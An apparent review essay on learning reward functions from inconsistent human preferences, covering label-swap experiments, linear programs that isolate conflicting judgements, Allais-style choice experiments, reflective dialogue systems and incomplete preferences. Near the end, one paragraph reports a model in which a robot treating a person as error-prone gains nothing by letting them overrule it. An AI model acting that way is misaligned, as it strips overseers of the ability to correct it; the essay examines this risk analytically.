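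| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the model trained without swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Wu sees this as a failure of the accuracy score, which hides the damage. The Boltzmann model suggests a less alarming explanation for part of it. If people prefer A to B with probability P and a fraction ε of the labels are swapped at random, A wins with probability

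P′ = (1 − 2ε) × P + ε

Suppose A wins 90% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 2.2 points at β = 1. If 19% of the labels are randomly swapped, A wins 75% of the time and the gap halves to 1.1 points. But A stays ahead until half of the labels are swapped, so random swaps can shrink the gap without changing the ranking.

A network trained on limited data does make more ranking mistakes as the labels get worse, and Wu found that these mistakes lead to worse choices of answer. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The reward model trained without swaps then scored the picks. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and at 50% they were no better. The scores each reward model gave its own picks still rose as it chose from more answers. This would happen with any scores,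 even random ones, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. A designer therefore can't use a reward model's own scores to check whether it is choosing well.

Wu also found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in reward nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu argues that this makes choice blindness especially harmful, since language models were more likely to accept a false statement about their choice when their preference seemed weak. But the experiment reversed every label on the close pairs, whereas an annotator who couldn't tell two answers apart would get only about half of them wrong. Wu also chose the swap rates without measuring how often real annotators make such errors, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm wrong labels do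 in practice.

### Averaging unstable answers

The Boltzmann model best handles people who have no real attitude and answer at random. If they pick A half the time, the model correctly gives A and B equal reward. This requires enough answers to each question, or to similar ones. With only one answer per pair, a large network can learn the random choice as a preference.

Constructed preferences are harder to average out. Suppose 60% of people prefer A when a question asks which answer is "safer", but only 40% do when it asks which is "less harmful". If every annotator sees the first wording, the fitted gap will be 0.4 points in favour of A, no matter how many annotators answer. If equal numbers see each wording, the fitted gap will be zero. Neither figure is obviously correct, but we can at least see from the second dataset that the wording matters.

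A more elaborate model could include a reliability for each annotator and an effect for each question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but argue that the model would still treat all four kinds of answer as degrees of the same noise, although some should be handled by asking a better question and others by leaving the answer out. The model also can't estimate the effect of a question's wording unless people have seen more than one wording.

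Repeating some questions is a cheap way to find out how serious the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 other questions between the original and the repeat. They estimate that the smallest version adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

### Asking about an unstable answer

When a repeated question gets two different answers, a designer can also be asked to resolve the conflict. This could work well for the answer about Kanye West. The designer would have to decide whether a chatbot should stay neutral about public figures, and could record the decision for later questions. For the reply to "Hello", the designer may have no preference, and will make one up if forced to choose. A request for a correction should therefore allow the answer "no preference".

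The choice-blindness results suggest a more serious risk, that asking people to explain a mistaken click could lead them to defend it. Suppose the commuter prefers the motorway to the main road and the main road to the coast road, but accidentally clicks the coast road when comparing it with the motorway. The system finds the cycle and asks why they preferred the coast road to the motorway. The commuter might remember the sea view and give that as the reason.

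Defending a swapped judgement may even lead a person to hold it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in such experiments can like the swapped option more when asked straight afterwards. In a related study, *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, even arbitrary choices made people like the chosen option more, but only if they believed they had made the choice themselves. Presenting a record as the person's own choice could therefore influence the preference it is meant to check.

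Wu's participants, however, had no reason to suspect a mistake and could see only one answer. People asked for a correction learn that their answers conflict, and people often revise their choices when they see a rule that those choices break. The designer can also make the request safer by showing both options again and hiding the earlier answer. Asking for a reason helps too. In a third of Wu's swaps, the explanation fitted the original choice and not the swapped one, so anyone comparing the explanation with the recorded choice could have spotted the false record. Filtering suspect labels automatically avoids leading questions, but it gives up the chance to hear the person's reasons.

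None of the studies here tested whether people correct a genuine mistake when they see a conflict. If the commuter confirms the wrong click and withdraws the preference for the motorway over the main road, the system will rank the main road first and the motorway last.

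## Finding conflicting judgements with a linear program and asking for a revision

Some conflicts, like the one between the commuter's two journeys, contain no cycle. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several costs and benefits, find these conflicts with linear programming. Linear programming is a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a quantity subject to linear inequalities. The analysts then take the conflicting answers back to the person who gave them.

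### Two answers about a lockdown

Suppose a designer needs a reward function for software that recommends responses to an epidemic. Each plan leads to some number of critical cases, counted in hundreds, and some number of weeks of lockdown, written as (cases, weeks). Its total penalty is w1 × cases + w2 × weeks. Neither weight can be negative, because nobody wants more illness or a longer lockdown for its own sake. The designer prefers (2, 10) to (4, 4), and (6, 2) to (4, 6).

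The first answer means that 2w1 + 10w2 < 4w1 + 4w2, or w1 > 3w2. The designer would accept six more weeks of lockdown to prevent 200 critical cases, so they must consider a hundred cases worse than three weeks of lockdown. The second answer means that 6w1 + 2w2 < 4w1 + 6w2, or w1 < 2w2. The designer would accept 200 more cases to avoid four weeks of lockdown, so they must consider a hundred cases less bad than two weeks.

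The two answers mean that w1 − 3w2 > 0 and 2w2 − w1 > 0. Adding these inequalities gives −w2 > 0, so w2 would have to be negative. The answers don't form a cycle, but no permitted weights satisfy both. If negative weights were allowed, w1 = −2.5 and w2 = −1 would satisfy both answers, but they would describe a designer who prefers more illness and more lockdowns.

### Testing the answers and isolating the conflict

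With forty answers and six features, a designer needs software to do this. The program looks for the weights that satisfy every answer by the widest possible margin, t:

maximise t, subject to

2w1 − 6w2 ≥ t

4w2 − 2w1 ≥ t

w1 + w2 = 1, w1 ≥ 0, w2 ≥ 0

Each answer adds one constraint, whose left side is how much better the chosen plan scores than the rejected one. The weights must sum to one because otherwise doubling them would double the margin t. If the largest possible t is positive, some weights fit all the answers. Here it is −0.29, so the answers conflict. Some reward-learning methods use the same kind of linear program.

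The software then finds out which answers are responsible by leaving out one at a time and running the program again. If the remaining answers still conflict, it discards the one it left out. Otherwise, it puts that answer back. Suppose the designer has also said that a hundred cases are worse than one week of lockdown but less bad than six. The software discards both of these answers because the conflict remains without them. It keeps the original two because leaving out either one ends the conflict. The result is a smallest conflicting set, in which every answer is necessary for the conflict.

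A smallest conflicting set never contains more answers than there are weights. With two weights, each answer puts the ratio w1/w2 above or below some number. If no ratio fits every answer, one of the lower limits must be at least as high as one of the upper limits, and those two answers conflict on their own. Helly's theorem, a result about overlapping convex shapes, extends this to more weights. A designer with six features never has to review more than six answers at once, even after giving forty.

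One answer can belong to several of these conflicting sets. If a fifth answer meant that a hundred cases are worse than 2.5 weeks, it would conflict with the second answer too. Changing the second answer would then remove every conflict, whereas keeping it would mean changing two others. Software can search for the fewest answers to change by giving each one a binary variable, although this makes the problem harder than an ordinary linear program. The result is some evidence about which answer is mistaken, but the first and fifth answers could instead share a misunderstanding.

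A quicker method minimises the total amount by which the weights violate the answers, but the answer it picks out can depend arbitrarily on how far apart the compared plans are. In the example, the best weights only just satisfy the first answer and violate the second. If the first question had compared (3, 7) with (4, 4), the answer would still have meant that a hundred cases are worse than three weeks. But the plans would have been closer together, so violating that answer would have added half as much to the total, and the best weights would have violated it instead of the second.

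Software that chooses its questions efficiently may never find a conflict at all. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) describes a method for advising people whom an algorithm has turned down, for a job for example, on the change that would take them the least effort. The method asks the question that cuts closest to the middle of the feasible region, so some weights normally remain whichever answer the person gives. In the lockdown example, the first answer leaves only ratios above 3, so an efficient method would skip the second question, which tests whether the ratio is above or below 2. To catch mistakes, a designer has to include some questions that seem redundant.

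### Richer judgements

A linear program can also test models more complex than a weighted sum of costs. Mayag, Grabisch and Labreuche (2011), in *Dealing with inconsistencies in the representation of ordinal information*, use the 2-additive Choquet integral, which allows interactions between pairs of criteria. For example, few cases and a short lockdown together could be worth more than the sum of their separate benefits. The decision maker compares two invented options at a time, each satisfactory on at most two criteria and neutral on the others, and says which is better or that they are equal. Their algorithm handles sets of answers that even this model cannot represent. With ten criteria the model has 45 possible interactions, but it is still linear in its unknown values.

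In 2010 the same three researchers published an interactive algorithm that also uses judgements about how strong a preference is. It tests the judgements with a linear program, isolates those in conflict and recommends how the decision maker could revise them. Suppose someone calls X's advantage over Y large, Y's advantage over Z small, and X's advantage over Z small. The order X, Y, Z contains no cycle, but the strengths conflict. X's advantage over Z is the sum of the other two, so it must be bigger than X's advantage over Y and can't be small if that one is large. Relabelling X's advantage over Z as large, or X's advantage over Y as small, would remove the conflict without reversing any preference.

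### Possible repairs

The designer of the epidemic software now sees both answers side by side, with the trade-off each implies. The repairs lead to different decisions, for example when the software chooses between (5, 3) and (3, 8).

| Repair | A hundred cases are as bad as | Choice between (5, 3) and (3, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the first answer | less than 2 weeks | (5, 3) |
| Reverse the second answer | more than 3 weeks | (3, 8) |
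| Mark both as near ties, within one week | 2.5 weeks | equal |
| Add a feature | an amount that varies | depends on further answers |

Reversing an answer is right if the designer misread a number or hadn't thought through the trade-off. Marking an answer as a near tie means the designer accepts either order of the two plans, as long as their costs are close. If only one answer becomes a near tie, the other still requires the costs of the tied plans to differ by the equivalent of more than two weeks of lockdown. If both become near ties, a difference of one week is enough. Marking near ties therefore makes sense only if a week or two seems minor to the designer.

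Real ties in people's preferences are common. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which 138 people could choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most chose roughly as if they had a consistent ranking with at least one real tie, and typically more than three.

Nguyen and colleagues allow for ties and errors in every question. In their method, an answer means only that the chosen option is at most a fixed margin worse than the other. With a margin of one week, the two lockdown answers would no longer conflict. But if software applies such a margin automatically, the designer never learns that there was a conflict to think about.

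The designer may also stand by both answers. The first question was about a rise from 200 to 400 critical cases and the second about a rise from 400 to 600. Perhaps the first rise matters more because hospitals fill up at 300 and cancel other operations. If each additional hundred cases subtracts 4 points up to 400 and 1 point beyond that, and a week of lockdown subtracts 1 point, both answers are consistent.

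But the lockdowns also differed. The first question was about extending one from four weeks to ten, and the second from two weeks to six. Perhaps the early weeks cause most of the harm, which would explain the answers equally well. Asking whether (4, 2) is better than (2, 6) can distinguish the two explanations. The designer should prefer (2, 6) if only the harm from cases varies, and (4, 2) if only the harm from lockdown varies. This question is worth asking before adding a feature, because someone who adds one for every conflict can eventually fit any answers that contain no cycle or direct contradiction, even mistaken ones.

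A Boltzmann fit would produce a compromise, as it did for the commuter's two journeys, without offering the designer these choices. If a week of lockdown counts as one point, the best fit makes a hundred cases worth 2.5 points, whatever the value of β. It rates (5, 3) and (3, 8) as equal, as if the designer had marked both answers as near ties. With β = 1, the fitted model gives each of the original answers a probability of only 27%. This is a sign of a problem, but it doesn't identify which repair the designer would choose. If nothing fixes the value of a week, the best fit to these two answers sets both weights to zero, as if the designer cared about neither illness nor lockdown.

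### Savage changes his mind

Economists have argued for decades about whether people who break a rule of consistent choice want to correct themselves. The argument goes back to a lunch during a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952. The French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to make two hypothetical choices, first between Gambles 1 and 2 below, then between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets.

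| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Under expected utility theory, which he was defending at the conference, every prize has a fixed value and a gamble is worth the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities. If $500,000 is worth u, $2,500,000 is worth v, and nothing is worth zero, then choosing Gamble 1 means that u > 0.1v + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.1v. Choosing Gamble 4 means the opposite, that 0.1v > 0.11u. As with the lockdown plans, no values fit the choices, even though the choices among the four options form no cycle.

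*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs what Savage did next. Allais had described the gambles only by their probabilities, and Savage rewrote them as the lottery in the table. Within each pair, both gambles give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets shouldn't affect the choice. On the other eleven tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between a certain $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the certain $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. "I have corrected an error," he wrote, although he still felt drawn to his original choices.

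Savage could not have known which choice to change from the inconsistency alone, since switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would also have removed it. Dietrich and colleagues argue that he found the answer by looking at the gambles in a new way. The original description leads people to compare a 90% chance of winning nothing with an 89% chance, which seem almost the same. The table draws attention to ticket 1, where one gamble pays $500,000 and the other pays nothing. When a designer resolves a conflict on a screen, the screen's layout could influence the decision in a similar way.

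Allais thought that Savage's first choices were reasonable. As Mongin (2017) explains, a very prudent person might take a guaranteed half a million, but choose the gamble with the higher average payoff when both options are risky. Mongin considers this a possible reason for the choices, and a stronger one if the person follows it as a general rule and would defend it when challenged. In Allais's view, such a person hasn't made a mistake, because the theory leaves out something they care about, which is certainty.

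### Arguments that work in both directions

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's. Those who had broken Savage's rule then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's choices. When everyone chose again, breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) points to two larger recent experiments that support this result.

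In the first of those, 147 people chose between gambles for real money. Of the 60 who had broken the rule, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. But of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to Allais's choices after reading the argument for them. The share of people who broke the rule was about 40% both before and after they read the arguments. If a request for a correction argues for one answer, the person's revised answer may therefore reflect the argument more than what they want.

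### When Choices Are Mistakes

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid this problem by having people choose the rules themselves. Their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, first saw general rules drawn with coloured circles, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C". For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then answered 33 questions about lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had selected these questions because people often break the rules when answering them.

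Finally, participants saw each of their conflicts on a screen, with the rule they had picked next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any decision could count for payment, including the original ones.

Participants wanted to follow the six standard rules about 85% of the time, but those who picked a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. The table shows what they did about the conflicts. The rows don't add up to 100% because some people changed their choices but still broke the rule, or both changed their choices and dropped the rule.

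| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer when a question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't switch when an option you rejected disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Don't choose in a cycle | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't switch when a part shared by both lotteries changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Don't switch when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
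| Take the lottery with better chances of high prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the six | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The last row is the main control for pressure to conform. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A", in the same format and with the same payments. Participants picked these only about 11% of the time. When their choices broke an opposite rule, they were more likely to drop the rule than to change the choices. People who only wanted to obey the researchers would have treated both kinds of rule alike. However, participants did change their choices to fit an opposite rule in 20% of conflicts, so some of the 47% probably reflects a general tendency to go along with rules.

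People corrected cycles about twice as often as conflicts like Savage's, which break the rule about mixing with a third lottery. This matters for reward learning because the lockdown conflict is more like Savage's than like a cycle. But leaving a conflict unresolved doesn't necessarily mean that someone has considered it and stands by both answers. The rule about better chances was the most popular of the six, and breaking it is hard to defend, yet people left almost half of those conflicts alone. They may not have understood what was wrong. They may also have been tired, since they left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, although this difference could be due to chance.

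Two gaps in the experiment make the corrections harder to interpret. Participants couldn't say that two lotteries were equally good, so some of the "mistakes" may have been arbitrary choices between lotteries they liked equally. The researchers also never invited people to revise choices that already followed the rules, partly to avoid tiring them. It is therefore unclear how many choices people would have changed just because they had a second chance.

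### Which corrections hold up

An online version with 500 people, which tested only the rule about mixing with a third lottery, was less encouraging. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. Changing a choice to fit this rule is therefore weak evidence that someone has found a mistake.

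Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, weighting participants more equally and testing each rule separately. People corrected their choices significantly more often for the standard rule than for its opposite with only two rules, the one against cycles and the one about a rejected option disappearing. For some of the other rules, there was too little data to tell. For example, only 5% of participants had picked the opposite of the rule about repeated questions, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that people are content to contradict themselves.

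The researchers then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about a rejected option disappearing. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The difference supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's claim that people see some of these violations as mistakes. But the 21% is far lower than the 71% found in the laboratory by the same measure. A designer revising answers about their own system may be more careful than someone filling in an online survey, but neither experiment tested this.

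Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons why people rarely correct their violations of some rules. People may reject the rule that Savage broke, and they may not understand how the more complicated rules apply to their choices. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different responses. If someone rejects the rule, they need a model with another feature, but if they are confused, they need a clearer explanation.

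### How to ask

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes two ways to study these mistakes. Researchers can ask people to endorse a general rule before showing them that they broke it, or confront them with their choices directly. The direct approach seems better suited to a reward function. The rule behind the lockdown conflict is that every hundred cases does the same harm, and a designer may have no opinion about this until a particular pair of answers raises the question.

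Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, offer a model for such a request. They showed people which of their hypothetical choices about investing for retirement were inconsistent and let them reconsider. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, this procedure explains the inconsistency without mentioning a rule, so people have no rule to obey. For the lockdown plans, the request could offer the designer every repair and the option of leaving the conflict as it is.

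The designer may leave the conflict unresolved, perhaps because they think illness and lost freedom can't be traded off at a fixed rate. The software can then set aside the two conflicting answers. The other two imply that a hundred cases are as bad as between one and six weeks of lockdown. That range is too wide to settle the choice between (5, 3) and (3, 8), so the software would have to ask the designer about those two plans directly.

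## A route planner and a dialogue system that ask users to reconsider

A designer using a linear program has to reconsider their answers only when no weights can satisfy all of them. Other systems ask people to reconsider much more often, for example whenever they change a setting.

### A robot route planner

An early example comes from Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020), in *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*. Their robot crosses a grid map, and the user chooses its objective, such as the shortest route or the safest one, which avoids crowded squares. The user also decides which part of the route the planner should explain, in how much detail, and in what vocabulary. Until the robot sets off, the user can change any of these settings. The planner compares the new settings with the old ones and follows these rules:

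| What changed | Question to the user | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective ("hard conflict") | Do you want a new objective? | Plan and explain a new route | Assume a mistake and ask for the settings again |
| Only the explanation ("soft conflict") | Do you just want a different explanation of the same route? | Write a new explanation | Assume a mistake and ask for the settings again |
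| Nothing ("no conflict") | Have you finished? | Send the robot off | Ask for different settings |

A "conflict" here means only that a new setting differs from the old one. Someone who switches from the shortest route to the safest after noticing a crowded passage hasn't contradicted themselves. The planner can't distinguish a change of mind from a slip, but the reason for the old setting doesn't matter because the robot hasn't moved yet. However, the planner can't detect a wrong setting that the user never changes.

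Boggess and colleagues tested the planner online with 88 people, 53 of whom changed their settings at least once while looking at nine map examples. Everyone also worked through three prepared changes, one for each row of the table, and 93% said they liked this feature. The study didn't measure whether the feature caught any mistakes, and the participants hadn't chosen the prepared changes themselves.

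Another result from the study suggests that this kind of approval is weak evidence. At the end, 92% of participants said they preferred explanations tailored to their settings over plain statements of the robot's moves. But when they chose between the two on each map, they picked the tailored explanation only 57% of the time.

### Learning what someone means by "respectful"

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) start from the idea that people often construct their preferences while answering questions, and try to help them do it more carefully. In their main study, participants taught a system what counts as respectful behaviour in a small game. Four agents each own an orchard, and a blue agent earns rewards for picking apples but nothing for collecting rubbish. Participants had to decide, for instance, whether the blue agent may enter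 a neighbour's orchard.

The dialogue has four steps:

1. The software groups recorded games by their features and picks the most typical one from each group, so that the examples differ.
2. The participant says whether the blue agent behaves respectfully in each example, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others. The participant explains why each one matters or doesn't. Anyone whose view has changed can go back and revise their comments.
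4. The language model uses the conversation to judge a second set of games. The participant then explains their view of the game with the most uncertain verdict.

The measure of uncertainty is

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

A game that the model rates 55% likely to be respectful and 45% disrespectful scores 0.9, while one rated 95% and 5% scores 0.1.

The researchers put the whole conversation in the language model's prompt and give a new game a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise. They don't fit a separate reward function, and their method has no β or explicit model of human error.

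### Different results on two tasks

After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 games, and Blair and colleagues checked how well the reward model predicted labels for games it hadn't seen. They compared it with a version that chose examples the same way and collected explanations but left out the reflective exchange in step 3. A second study used dilemmas in which a driverless car must stay on course or swerve, harming different people or animals. In total, 30 people took part.

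| | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Gain, with 95% interval | 9 points (5 to 13) | 12 points (4 to 27) |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(The scores for respectful behaviour are averages of the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful games, so guessing would score 50%.)

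The gain on the car dilemmas is less certain. Its interval is wide and lopsided, which suggests that a few of the nine participants account for much of the gain.

Participants used 12 different criteria to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set, so it isn't surprising that a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. They agreed more about the car, where eight of the nine considered the number of casualties and eight considered traffic rules. On that task, ordinary training on labels easily beat the dialogue.

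The dialogue needed only four to six examples per person, but it took an average of 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. At the speed participants worked, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. For the car dilemmas, a designer could therefore have got a more accurate model in less than half the time by asking for plain labels, although the earlier dialogue may have helped people label faster. For respectful behaviour, the longer dialogue produced the more accurate model. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an old language model, so a current one might make better use of the same conversations.

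The reflective exchange may help because people think harder, or because they give the language model more information. Only one of the nine people in the car study revised their comments, compared with seven of the 21 in the other study, but the average gain was no smaller. This suggests that explaining their criteria helps even when people don't change their minds.

In interviews, however, several participants described rethinking what respect meant after the language model suggested other features. They labelled the test games only after talking with the model. If the model suggested that collecting rubbish is respectful and a participant adopted the idea, their labels would match the suggestion in the model's prompt. The model would score well partly because it had influenced the definition it was supposed to learn. Labels collected before the dialogue would have shown how often this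 happened.

### Detecting changes, prompting reflection and resolving contradictions

Suppose someone prefers a 12-square route with no crowded squares to an 8-square route with one. They also prefer that 8-square route to a 10-square route with no crowded squares. The first preference implies that avoiding a crowded square is worth more than four extra squares of travel, while the second implies that it is worth less than two.

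The route planner wouldn't detect this contradiction, because no setting has changed. The person might notice it while explaining the two choices in a reflective dialogue, but no step in Blair and colleagues' algorithm checks whether the judgements are consistent. A linear program would find the contradiction, but it wouldn't help the person work out how much they mind crowds.

A system may also ask a question because it lacks information, even if the person has been consistent. Merker and colleagues' robot identifies which features a person's demonstrations left unclear, then chooses comparisons about those features.

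Success at one of these tasks is therefore not evidence of success at another. Boggess and colleagues found that people like confirming a change, and Blair and colleagues found that a reflective exchange improves predictions of later labels. Neither study counted contradictions before and after users reconsidered. The best evidence on resolving contradictions comes from the experiments on revising choices, where the results depended heavily on the rule and the setting.

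### When there is no ranking to find

All these requests assume that the person has an answer to give. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that people's preferences are often incomplete. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good, because they have no common measure for freedom and security. The paper calls this a preferential gap. A reward function can't represent one, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

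The small improvement test (Wang, 2025, *AI Agents and Hard Choices*) distinguishes a gap from a tie. Suppose the designer of the epidemic software can't choose between 500 critical cases with three weeks of lockdown and 300 cases with eight weeks. If the plans were equal, preventing one more case under either plan would make the designer prefer that plan. If the designer still has no preference, the plans weren't equal.

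Some philosophers argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because other people could exploit them. Suppose someone prefers A+ to A but can't rank either against B. They might swap A+ for B, then B for A, and end up with something worse than they started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one they have already passed up, so a gap in someone's preferences need not be a mistake.

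If so, a designer who has to resolve every conflict may create a ranking that wasn't there. An agent trained on that ranking would reliably push towards one outcome, even though the designer had never really preferred it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people in this way towards particular careers or kinds of society.

Baumann (2022) goes further in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* and argues that it can be rational to prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. On this view, even a cycle, where someone also prefers C to A, isn't necessarily a mistake.

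### Forced choices look like random errors

Preferential gaps can also produce the inconsistent answers that researchers usually treat as noise. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a person who cares about two values and has no fixed exchange rate between them. When forced to choose, the person uses whatever weight comes to mind, which varies from one occasion to the next around an average t. The chance of choosing X over Y is then approximately

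P(X over Y) = Φ( (t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|) )

Here d₁ and d₂ are X's advantages over Y on the two values, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve.

Suppose the values are health and freedom, with t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1.

| Advantage of X on health | Advantage of X on freedom | Average advantage | Chance of choosing X |
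|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −2 | +0.5 | 84% |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 100% |

The person always chooses X when it is better in both respects, but is inconsistent when the values conflict. A Boltzmann model based on the average advantage gives the same probability of choosing X in both cases, 62% at β = 1. If someone changes their answers only when the options involve a trade-off, a designer should suspect that they have no fixed exchange rate between the values. But someone with a fixed exchange rate could show the same pattern, because they may find trade-offs harder to judge. Benavoli and colleagues derived their result from an assumption about how people choose and did not test it on people.

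The researchers also worry about whether a robot will let a person overrule it. In their model, a robot that is certain what the person wants, but regards the person as error-prone, never gains by leaving the decision to them. Forcing a rational person to choose between incomparable options can make them look error-prone, which gives the robot a false reason to ignore them. Letting the person say that the options are incomparable removes that reason.

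The objection about creating a ranking also applies to fitting a statistical model to the original answers. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, most of a person's answers follow the average weight, so a reward function fitted to enough of them will rank every pair of options by a weight that the person never endorsed. Asking for a correction may instead make permanent whichever weight comes to mind during the review, but the designer at least knows about that decision and can reject it.

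### Someone still has to choose

Sixteen of the route planner's 88 users asked for the "shortest and safest path". These aims conflict when the shortest route goes through a crowd, but the robot must still take a route. Wang gives the example of driverless cars, which typically select each movement by minimising a weighted sum of penalties for danger, discomfort, slow progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and according to Wang, nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgement. If a designer declines to rank the options, whoever tunes the software may end up making the choice.

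Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to make trade-offs, such as buying groceries or planning a journey. The commuter's choice of route fits this description, but choosing how much illness to accept for a shorter lockdown may not. They propose that broader systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of maximising someone's preferences. Wang replies that these standards can conflict too.

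Wang also argues that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and form a preference without learning any new facts. When a designer does this, the new ranking isn't necessarily a defect, because deciding what the system should aim at is the designer's job. Recording the answer as a decision would help prevent anyone from later mistaking it for a preference the designer already had. A new ranking is much harder to defend when an annotator breaks a cycle just to finish a batch of work.

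A "no preference" button lets people decline to choose, but its meaning can be unclear. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot system that records whether each user likes an option, dislikes it or is indifferent. If nobody prefers any option but everyone is indifferent to at least one, the system finds no conflict. This makes sense for people who don't mind what happens, but it would be wrong for someone who can't choose between two epidemic plans because they care deeply about both.

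Adding an "incomparable" button may not solve this. Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, and points out that a small group of trained experts wouldn't represent everyone else. This is a serious problem for a survey of thousands of annotators, but a single designer can take the small improvement test, which needs only one or two more questions.

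To let the software act on the answer, Wang suggests using several reward functions with different acceptable weights and treating a choice as hard when they rank the options differently. In the epidemic example, the designer might accept any weight that makes a hundred cases as bad as between one and six weeks of lockdown. At one week, 500 cases with three weeks of lockdown is better than 300 cases with eight, and at six weeks the reverse is true. Preventing one more case doesn't change either ranking, so the method passes the small improvement test. Under every acceptable weight, however, 300 cases with four weeks is better than 500 cases with three.

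The calculation is the same as checking every weight in the feasible region, but the interpretation differs. More questions will narrow the range if the designer has one true weight, but not if every weight in the range is acceptable, in which case someone has to decide. Wang did not test the proposal and acknowledges that handing every hard choice to a person would be dangerous in a moving car.

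### Pointing out inconsistencies during training

Participants in AI safety forums have debated whether an AI system should point out inconsistencies in people's preferences and ask them to resolve these. The forum post *Inferring utility functions from locally non-transitive preferences* reports, as an encouraging result, that a neural network trained on comparisons that included a cycle still recovered roughly the right order and gave similar scores to the options near the cycle. One reader doubted that this approximation is right when preferences are very inconsistent, and suggested asking people to resolve the inconsistencies instead.

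In another forum exchange, someone made the same suggestion about an agent that learns from a person's rewards as it goes along. The reply was that the correction may come too late. Suppose the agent does something new, and the person's reward for it contradicts earlier ones. If the new judgement is right, the earlier rewards need correcting, but they have already changed the agent. The developers could keep a record of everything, return to an earlier version of the agent and retrain it with revised rewards, but this is hard with large models.

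The route planner avoids this problem because users confirm their settings before the robot moves. A designer can likewise check a set of answers before training starts. This check won't reveal a conflict about behaviour nobody has seen yet, so the objection still applies to agents that find new strategies during training.

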